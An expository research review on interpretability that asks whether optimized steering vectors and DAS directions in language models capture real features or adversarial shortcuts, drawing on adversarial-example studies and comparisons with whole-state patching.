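# Optimized steering directions: model features or adversarial shortcuts

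## Optimized steering directions and what it means for one to be a feature

A steering direction is a direction in a language model's internal state along which an outside edit changes the model's behavior. Researchers compute some steering directions by averaging the states a model produces on ordinary text. They find others by optimization, adjusting a vector step by step until the edited model behaves as they want. Optimized directions often have a larger effect, but it is unclear what the optimization has found. The direction may represent a concept the model already uses, or it may be a change to the internal state that ordinary text would never cause but that happens to yield the right output. The difference matters to interpretability researchers, who treat these directions as evidence about how models work, and to developers who want to use them as safety controls.

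Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. Steering by addition alters the vector partway through:

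h → h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, v is the steering vector, and α, the steering factor, sets the strength and sign of the steering. The model's weights don't change. For example, in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add a vector for a power-seeking persona at every token position. A positive α makes the model's answers favor gaining power, and a negative α makes them shun it.

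### Ways to obtain the vector

The cheapest method is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on inputs that show the target behavior and on inputs that show its opposite, and subtract one average state from the other:

v = mean(h | target behavior) − mean(h | opposite behavior)

In a common version, contrastive activation addition, both classes contain the same multiple-choice questions and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what the questions have in common cancels out. The method can still fail. Cao and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat a question about whether to keep quiet about buried gold, appended the greedy answer and added the wealth-seeking vector, but the model went on to recommend honesty. Though this is a single case, it shows that the model's state at an answer letter need not be the state from which it would act on that answer.

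A researcher can instead steer with the weights of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the internal state. For instance, the probe might be p(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the internal state and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. After fitting the probe, the researcher sets v = w. Neither this method nor the difference of means uses the edited model's output to choose v.

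Training a vector on the model's output goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze GPT-2, in its version with 117 million parameters and a 768-number residual stream, and looked for a vector that would make it produce one chosen sentence x. Starting from random numbers, they followed the gradient of the sentence's log probability:

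v = argmax Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens of x; h + v)

This worked almost perfectly at the middle layers. With the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, GPT-2 reproduced the target sentences with a BLEU score of 100 (BLEU measures overlap with a reference text, and 100 is an exact match). The score was 34 at the embedding layer, before any computation, and under 7 just before the output. Subramani and colleagues also repeated the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences from books. For 63 of the sentences, all eight searches led to exact recovery. In a plot of 20 sentences, the eight vectors for each sentence formed a separate, tight cluster.

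It would be odd to conclude that GPT-2 had a feature for each of these sentences. A vector of 768 sixteen-bit numbers occupies 1,536 bytes, while the same researchers estimate that a text of 128 words takes about 896, so the vector has room for the sentence and more. To check for plain memorization, the researchers also tried shuffled sentences and random tokens as targets. Real sentences were the easiest to recover, followed by sentences with their tokens shuffled, then random tokens. The vectors therefore worked partly through what GPT-2 had learned about language. They were also partly organized by meaning. The researchers took the average vector for 100 negative restaurant reviews and subtracted the average for 100 positive ones. Adding twice this difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced "the taste is unpleasant." Adding it once left the sentence unchanged, and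 adding 1.5 times the difference made the output repeat the word "bitter".

Later work aims at a behavior and not at a sentence. The trainer collects many prompts x, each with a response y that shows the desired concept, and finds one vector for all of them by minimizing

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y; h + αv)

over all tokens of all responses. A standard example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge: the steered model should answer an unrelated question and bring in the bridge while doing so.

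Preference objectives add a response to move away from. The one that Cao and colleagues introduced, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), uses triples of a question q, a response r⁺ that shows the target behavior and a response r⁻ that shows the opposite. Write Δ(r) for the amount by which the edit raises the log probability of a response:

Δ(r) = log p(r | q; h + dv) − log p(r | q)

BiPO then minimizes the average of

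−log σ( dβ [Δ(r⁺) − Δ(r⁻)] )

where d is +1 or −1 at random. When d is +1, the loss falls as v makes the target response likelier relative to its opposite. When d is −1, the loss falls as −v does the reverse, so training fits both ends of the line at once. The constant β, usually 0.1, controls how far the edited model departs from the original. The method remains in use: *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes 32 BiPO vectors for relationship-seeking behavior in two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Intermediate layers again worked best.

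Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, object to the comparison with the original model. Text that mentions a bridge in answer to a programming question is text that the original model finds very improbable, and a loss that measures everything against that model will, they suspect, hold the vector back. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two responses under the edited model alone. For a steered response y⁺ and an ordinary response y, training increases

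(w/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x; h + αv) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x; h + αv)

in which |y| is the length of a response and the weight w grows when the original model finds the steered response unlikely. A matching term covers suppression. There the edit removes any positive component of h along v, and training makes the ordinary response the likelier one.

Wu and colleagues compared these objectives on AxBench, a benchmark for working a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the score is their harmonic mean. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B with the edit at layer 20. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite internal states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and the steering vector in that row is one of those directions.

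| Source of the steering | Score |
|---|---|
| Written instruction in the prompt, no vector | 1.075 |
| Vector from RePS | 0.892 |
| Vector from likelihood training | 0.788 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 |
| Vector from BiPO | 0.217 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.191 |

Likelihood training more than doubles the score of the difference of means, which is the practical reason to optimize. Rankings depend on the task, however. Cao and colleagues report that BiPO vectors steer personas and truthfulness more effectively than mean differences do, whereas on this set of concepts BiPO does worse. The steering strength α also matters. Researchers usually train v and then search for a good α, which requires sampling hundreds of responses for each vector. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train α and v together, and edit only a few prompt tokens because editing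 at every generated token can damage the quality of the text.

Researchers also train directions with reinforcement learning and distributed alignment search (DAS). In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples text from the edited model, scores it, and adjusts v to make high-scoring text more likely. DAS trains a direction so that swapping the state's component along it between two inputs also swaps the model's answers.

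### Four claims in one word

Every loss above depends on v only through the output of the edited model, so none of them measures whether the unedited model uses v. A researcher who reports a low loss and then calls v "the power-seeking feature" is therefore adding at least four separate claims to that result.

- Variation: ordinary inputs vary the direction. If v̂ is v scaled to length one, the number v̂·h should differ appreciably from one text to another. A random direction in a space of d dimensions holds on average 1/d of the total variance, which gives a baseline for comparison.
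- Use: the model's own computation uses the direction on those inputs. Moving v̂·h within the range that ordinary text covers should change what the model writes.
- Tracking: the direction follows the named concept in new contexts, including topics and phrasings absent from the data that produced v.
- Selectivity: changing the direction changes little else.

A direction is a feature if it satisfies the claims of variation, use and tracking. Controlling a model also requires selectivity, because removing a direction that is a feature for hostility could also damage the model's fluency. The four claims are independent enough that evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a direction can track a concept without the model using that direction, if the model uses some other quantity that rises and falls with the concept. Even a direction that satisfies all four claims can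 produce strange results at a large α, because the edit pushes v̂·h far past any value that ordinary text reaches.

An adversarial direction changes the output strongly even though ordinary inputs barely vary it or the model does not normally use it. A direction can also meet the behavioral target through an effect that is real but trivial. Ignoring a final rescaling step, the logit of a word is u·h, where u is that word's row in the model's output matrix and h is the last layer's state. Adding αu to h therefore raises the logit by α‖u‖² and makes the word more likely. Suppose a trainer wants a model to agree with its users and scores an answer by whether it begins with "Yes". A vector that favors the word "Yes" meets the target. Ordinary inputs vary this direction, and the model uses it whenever it answers a question, but it has little to do with agreement. If a user asks whether anything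 is wrong with a plan, for example, "Yes" is a criticism. Both kinds of direction are shortcuts, meaning that they meet the behavioral target without changing the intended concept, but they require different tests because each violates a different condition for being the intended feature.

Some evidence suggests that shortcuts are common among trained vectors. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for 20 human values, such as benevolence and conformity. A theory in psychology arranges these values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. If the vectors capture the values, the angles between them should resemble the angles on the circle. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, mean-difference vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory, and a method that works through sparse autoencoder features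 reached 0.51. Two kinds of gradient-trained vector, including BiPO, had correlations of 0.11 and 0.12, which are not distinguishable from zero and are below the 0.22 for the model's raw states, but their steering performance was comparable to that of the other vectors.

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that many output-trained methods rely on shortcuts. That seems plausible, but the measurement could also be low because a trained vector contains the right direction plus a large component specific to its training run. That component would distort the angles between vectors without making the vector's effect any less genuine. The circle is also a theory of how people organize values, and a model might organize them differently. The result is relevant to tracking but has almost no bearing on variation or use.

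### Adversarial examples in image models

The suspicion that optimization finds artificial solutions comes from computer vision. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still classify it correctly. For a classifier f and an image x, it is an image x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where ε is small enough that the change is hard to see. The standard method for finding one, projected gradient descent, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step along it, clips the result to within ε of the original, and repeats. Training a steering vector is nearly the same procedure. In both cases, gradient steps adjust numbers fed into a frozen network, and the output is the only measure of success.

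For some years researchers tended to regard adversarial examples as defects of the network, the result of overfitting or of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

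E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation an attacker is allowed to make:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can flip it with a change too small for people to notice.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, say of a dog, until a standard classifier labeled it as another class, say cat, and then changed its label to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. If the perturbations only exploited arbitrary defects of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing that helped on this test.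 It reached 63.3% accuracy when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so a classifier relying on their visible content would learn the wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations evidently contained patterns associated with cats in real photographs.

A pattern can therefore be predictive without being meaningful to people. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to a human reader. Similarly, an optimized steering direction might correspond to a property that varies across ordinary inputs and that the model uses, yet match no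 concept that people have a name for.

The replies narrowed the argument more than they overturned it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbed images contained faint traces of robust features, and attributed to them at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label experiment. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no usable pattern. The method adds a term to the attacker's loss so that the perturbed image must fool one network while a group of separately trained networks still classifies it correctly. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on their target but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained network, where ordinary attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabeled-data experiment with them, the new classifier scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs,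 compared with 23.7% when the experiment used ordinary attacks. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result, but replied that they had never claimed features explain every adversarial example, and that the failure of these attacks to transfer fitted their account of why other attacks do.

Both kinds exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured their proportions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of each classifier from different random seeds and counted an attack on the original as a bug if it did not also move the copies. When the attacker could change each color value by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier were bugs by their loosest threshold. At 8 steps the share was 0.2%, which suggests that a bigger push is not necessarily more artificial, at least for pixels and at these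 small sizes. Bugs were also fragile. After a random crop, flip or slight rotation, 86% of images built to fool only one network went back to their correct label, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. Crawford and colleagues say the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

Other authors doubt that a perturbation which looks like noise must be unrelated to anything people would recognize. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, describe non-robust features that seem meaningless by themselves but are entangled with robust, meaningful ones. A newer line of work offers a mechanism for such entanglement. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, so the directions for different features cannot all be at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability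 from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the internal state as a sum of feature directions vᵢ of length one with strengths aᵢ. What the network reads off for feature j is then

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summing over all i other than j

Interference is the sum of the small overlaps between features, weighted by the features' strengths. On natural inputs, most of the strengths are zero, so interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that natural data never produces, so that the overlaps add up in one direction. Stevinson and colleagues found that, in small networks whose geometry they could calculate, gradient-based attacks closely matched the predicted best attack, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.92. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements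 converged.

Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that it may be the primary cause. In their toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they show only that training for robustness changes superposition.

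If this account is right, an optimized vector is harder to classify as either a feature or an adversarial direction. It could consist entirely of components that the model uses, each too weak to notice, in a mixture that no text would produce. Many such mixtures are possible in language models. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and its vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens, so even the directions for single output tokens must overlap.

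### How much a single vector can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, carried the attack over to language models directly. The models were small by present standards, from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort gave each one a context of random tokens, added a perturbation to the residual stream at the first a token positions, just after the embedding layer, and optimized the perturbation until the model continued with a chosen sequence of t tokens. The target tokens were random as well, so no knowledge of language could help. Control of one position was enough to dictate about 24 tokens exactly in the smallest Pythia model and more than 100 in the larger ones. The longest sequence that the attack achieved half of the time followed a simple law:

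t_max = κ·f·a / n

Here f is the fraction of the dimensions the attacker may change, n is the number of context-and-target pairs the same perturbation must work for, and κ is a constant for each model. Doubling the number of attacked positions doubles the length of text the attacker can dictate.

Fort explains the law by counting bits. The residual stream at one position consists of d numbers of p bits each, so the attacker sets d·p bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits, which makes κ·log₂V bits of output in all. The ratio

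χ = d·p / (κ·log₂V)

is the number of input bits that the attacker spends to fix one bit of output. For the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, d is 2,048 and p is 16, which gives 32,768 bits going in. With κ at about 128 and nearly 16 bits per token, some 2,000 bits come out, and χ is about 16. Across the Pythia family χ stayed between 15 and 25 while the models grew fortyfold, although Microsoft's Phi-1 came out at 49. The absolute values deserve some caution, since a network probably does not make use of all 16 bits of each number. The regularity supports Fort's view that attacks succeed because the attacker controls a large space and asks for a comparatively small result.

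Fort used gradient descent on a language model's internal states to make it output a hundred random tokens. The model has no feature for those hundred tokens, so the result shows, more clearly than Subramani's sentences do, that this method can produce an exact output without finding anything the model represents.

A steering vector is much more constrained than Fort's perturbation because a single v has to serve every prompt in its training set. The division by n reflects this constraint. Wu and colleagues trained each of their vectors for the Gemma-2 models on 72 pairs of responses. If the law held for n = 72, a single vector for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model could dictate fewer than two arbitrary tokens on each of 72 unrelated prompts. This estimate is rough, because Fort tested only up to n = 8 and steering vectors usually act at a middle layer and at many positions. Still, it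 makes it unlikely that a shared vector works by storing a separate response for each prompt.

The tighter budget does not prevent a shortcut that is the same on every prompt. Specifying an arbitrary yes or no for each of two thousand prompts takes two thousand bits. A behavior such as refusing every request takes far fewer, however many prompts there are, because the answer does not vary. A single direction that pushes the model toward a refusal, or toward the word that usually begins one, meets the target on every prompt.

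## Comparing a trained direction with a copy of the whole state

The first evidence for an optimized direction is usually the size of its effect on the output. That size is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same part of the model contributes when no direction is trained. Whole-state patching measures this by replacing the full internal state at one place in the model with its value from a run on another input. The inserted state comes from the model's own computation, and nothing is fitted.

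### Copying a state, and copying part of one

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, illustrate the method with a movie review. The base input calls the movie "sweet", adds that the writer "cherished" it, and ends with "This movie is". The source input has "vile" and "hated" in those two places. The expected next words are "great" for the base and "terrible" for the source. The patch takes four steps:

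1. Run the model on the source input and save its state h′ at the chosen layer and token position.
2. Run the model on the base input as far as the same place, where its state is h.
3. Replace h with h′ and let the model compute everything that follows.
4. Measure how far the output moved toward the source's answer.

The output measure z is the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great". T is the change in z when the whole input changes from base to source, and G is the change in z that the patch causes. After the last layer, only a rescaling and the output matrix remain, so patching the final state (the last layer's output at the last token) gives G = T exactly. Patching a single position in the middle of the model often gives a G smaller than T, because later layers also use the other positions, whose states still come from the base run. In the review, for example, copying only the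 adjective's state or only the verb's state at layer 2 gives a G of roughly half of T.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) copies only part of the state. In its simplest form it swaps the component along one direction d of length one:

h → h + (d·Δ)d, where Δ = h′ − h

The edited state has the source's value along d and keeps the base's values in all perpendicular directions. Training starts from a random d. For each pair of inputs, the trainer makes the swap, computes the cross-entropy loss −log p(source's answer), and updates d by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general form, which rotates the state into new coordinates, swaps the first k of them and rotates back. The implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability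 methods, saves computation by learning only the k directions instead of the full rotation.

Researchers often score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that a hypothesized algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, that is, whether (w = x) = (y = z). They hypothesized that the network first computes w = x and y = z separately. DAS found parts of the first layer where 100% of swaps gave the predicted answer, compared with at most 73% for groups of individual neurons.

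DAS can score perfectly even when researchers have misidentified what it found. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS again scored 100%, this time on what looked like a representation of the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". A second search then split that representation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model was storing the words and not yet the relation. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that guessed at random. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as a sign that DAS cannot build entirely new behavior out of random structure. The rise in accuracy is also a warning that a large enough space contains some swaps that work even in an untrained network.

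In published results, patching a direction trained with DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In another case, a single DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state gives exactly 100%. If these scores measured what the model computes, a direction would contribute more than the whole state that contains it.

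### Directions that join two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described one way in which a swap can succeed although the model does not use the direction. A swap needs two things from d. The two inputs must differ along d, or there is nothing to copy, and a change along d must be able to affect the output. A trained direction can get these properties from two unrelated sources:

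d = (disconnected + dormant) / √2

The disconnected part varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the dormant part would affect the output but stays the same across inputs. The difference used in the swap therefore comes entirely from the disconnected part, but the swap applies it along both parts, which activates the dormant one.

Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. If x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces the state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had changed, although the third coordinate is still 1.

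This direction passes simple tests of both variation and use, so to establish use, a researcher also has to show that the variation and the effect come from the same part of the direction.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something to someone, where the model should predict "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work had found that attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, signal in layers 7 and 8 whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP, a small network that acts on each position separately, sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to play no significant role. Its 3,072 internal numbers pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions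 are disconnected from the output.

They trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The table gives the average percentage drop in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average. Above 100%, it prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the swap.

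| What the patch replaces | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the entire MLP state made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but the trained MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a component of the direction that has no influence on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices.

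The residual stream direction is their example of a success. Its cosine similarity with the gradient of the later heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. It also kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, which here means the part invisible to the three heads that do most of the copying. Yet this direction also had a larger effect than a copy of the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

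Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They mainly objected to the test that removes the disconnected part. In the toy network, the third coordinate is the obvious faithful direction, but (0, 0, 1) also has a component that doesn't affect the output. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along what remains yields 1.8, while the full swap yields 5. The test would therefore reject the right answer too. More generally, they argue that there is no reason to expect the variation caused by inputs to avoid directions that later layers ignore.

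Wu and colleagues also thought the experimental evidence was weak. They saw flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Their own runs flipped 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The logit difference can fall by half while the model's behavior stays the same, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The original paper also included an experiment on changing facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, with a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction may only return the one answer used to train it.

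The objection to the toy example is correct, and Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the toy network's coordinates swaps the faithful and illusory roles. They reply that real models have meaningful boundaries between attention heads and MLPs, which such a rotation would have to cross. On the metric, they argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the log odds matters even if it flips few answers on its own.

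But the objection doesn't affect the comparison between the trained direction and the entire MLP, which doesn't require splitting anything into parts. The MLP could still contain two signals about name position that cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely to be common, and the output receives only the sum. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure, which is a reasonable description of what an edit can make the network do but doesn't show that the unedited network does it.

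### When a part exceeds the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the excess without having to settle what counts as an illusion. Let w be the gradient of z with respect to the state, so that a small change v in the state changes z by about w·v. Copying the whole state changes it by Δ, which gives

G ≈ w·Δ

A swap along d changes the state by (d·Δ)d, and its effect is

e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

The changes along a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, and so on add up to Δ, so to first order their effects add up to G. One direction can have a larger effect than G only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number, meaning that the rest of the state change moves the output in the opposite direction.

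In a two-dimensional example, changing the input moves the state by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. The best single direction is about (0.924, 0.383), halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to each. Swapping along it moves the state by (0.854, 0.354) and has an effect of 1.207. The effect is larger than 1 because the swap moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. Copying the rest of the state adds the perpendicular movement, (0.146, −0.354), which has an effect of −0.207. This cancels the movement along the second coordinate and brings the total change back to (1, 0) and the total effect back to 1.

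If the gradient is w = (0, 1), the output depends only on the second coordinate, and copying the whole state has no effect. The best direction is now (0.707, 0.707). Swapping along it moves the state by (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output by 0.5. This is Makelov and colleagues' construction, in which the first coordinate is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

With many input pairs, the average effect of a direction is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. The sum of M's eigenvalues is the effect of copying the whole state, and the largest eigenvalue is the most that one direction can achieve. If all pairs share one gradient direction, both quantities depend on the angle θ between that direction and the average change of the state:

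largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 and 3.38 at 80. A swap along either the average change or the gradient gives exactly the whole-state effect. Every direction strictly between them gives a larger effect, so a method has to combine the two to exceed the whole-state effect. A difference of means does not combine them, at least when all the pairs change the state along one line, but optimizing an objective that keeps improving as the effect grows will.

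A direction can still be illusory without producing an excess. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, θ is about 72 degrees and the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. Not every task allows an excess. For example, if two pairs have perpendicular gradients and each changes the state along its own gradient, no single direction achieves more than half of the whole-state effect.

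### Measurements in fourteen models

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the account on 90 tasks from six published sources, covering grammar, sentiment, facts and the Mary-and-John sentences. They used fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. Each pairing of a task with a model counts as one case, and 1,168 cases had enough test data and a clear effect of the input.

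They began at the final state, where the whole-state effect is exactly T, and trained DAS from the same random starting directions with different objectives. With cross-entropy, the trained direction exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases in which any single direction could. The median effect in each model lay between 1.64T and 3.00T. They then changed only the objective:

- A squared error, (e − T)² for each pair, is smallest when the swap does exactly what changing the input does. It ended a median of 3.0% from T.
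- CDAS, which Yuntai Bao, Xuhong Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026, compares the whole distribution over next words after the swap with the distribution in the source run, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its median effect in each model was 0.91T to 1.06T.

Cross-entropy overshoots because it reaches zero only when the source's answer has a probability of one, and the unedited model is not that certain even on the source input. As expected from theory, it fell short on some grammar tasks where the base answer was "ever", a word to which the models already gave a probability below 1%. Most of the possible effect on those tasks would have come from lowering that word's logit further, which barely changes the cross-entropy.

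The angle between the average change and the gradient, measured before training, predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. This range excludes Gemma-2-9B, which squashes its final logits and fits a first-order account less well. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, so most of the change that an input makes to the final state is perpendicular to the direction that determines the answer. In the three model families with several sizes, the largest possible effect, in multiples of T, grew by a median of 24% to 41% from the smallest model to the largest.

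Directions trained on some Mary-and-John templates still exceeded T on unseen templates in all 13 cases with two names. Testing on held-out data can detect a direction that overfits particular training examples, but not an overshoot that all examples share. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction, mainly because no single direction could exceed T on those sentences.

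Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with cross-entropy to whole-state patching at sites inside six models of up to about a billion parameters, across 78 tasks. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, by a median of 0.14T. At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04T, but a tenth were 0.43T or more.

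Much of the trained direction's excess effect over the whole-state copy came from attention. In the movie review, copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the answer by 0.09T, and the trained direction moves it by 0.86T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held every later attention pattern at its value in the base run, nearly all of the excess disappeared. The direction had made the last word attend to the verb much more than in the base run. Across all sites, fixing attention removed 58% of the summed excess and preserved 90% of the summed whole-state effect.

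Inside the network, most sites carry only part of T, so directions trained with a squared error aimed at T still exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09T, compared with 0.11T for cross-entropy. CDAS also produced effects at most of the sites where the whole state had none. Only a squared error aimed at the site's own G produced effects close to G. Untrained directions can also exceed the whole-state effect. Outside the Mary-and-John tasks, the direction halfway between the difference of means and the average gradient gave 2.11 times the summed whole-state effect, although those two directions gave only 0.88 and 0.93 times on their own.

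Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released CausalGym code passes the base and source token positions in swapped order, which affects the published results on 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting the order on those tasks raised the difference of means from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, while retrained DAS stayed at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. DAS therefore leads by exceeding the effect that the model's own state produces, which does not show that it locates the concept better.

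The sentiment direction is less clearly inflated. A rerun gave 114.7%, with an uncertainty band from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the published 109.8% may not differ from 100%. Accuracy scores can hide an excess, because two methods that both flip every answer get the same accuracy even if one shifts the logits three times as far.

### A procedure for reporting a trained effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check that works for a swapped direction produced by any method. It requires pairs of inputs and at most five patched runs of the model per test pair.

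1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site. Then patch the site together with one other region of the same layer, and subtract the effect of patching that other region alone. Use whichever setting gives the larger result on the training pairs, and measure it on the test pairs with a confidence interval. At the final state the answer is T, so no measurement is necessary.
2. Measure the trained direction's effect and divide it by the whole-state effect. If the interval for the ratio lies above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
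3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the trained effect is, don't conclude that the model uses the site.
4. In every case, repeat the trained swap with later attention patterns fixed at their base values, and report how much of the effect disappears.

The results for the movie review show how differently the same method can come out at different sites. Effects are in multiples of T.

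| Site | Trained direction | Whole state | Share of trained effect lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 88% |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, one direction carries part of what the site contributes, which is unremarkable. At "cherished", the site contributes, but most of the trained effect is excess. At "I", there is no sign that the model uses the site for this answer. At the final state, the excess comes entirely from the geometry of the swap, because the model already reads its answer from that position.

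The first step can miss some genuine use of a site because it patches only the last token of a region and at most one other region. The ratio also measures only the size of an effect, so a direction with a ratio of exactly one could still be the illusory direction of the toy network.

### Vectors that researchers add

Steering normally adds a fixed vector and has no source input to copy from. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only swaps and warn that their numbers do not apply to steering. A modified form of the first-order argument does apply, and it gives even less reason to expect trained vectors to match what inputs do.

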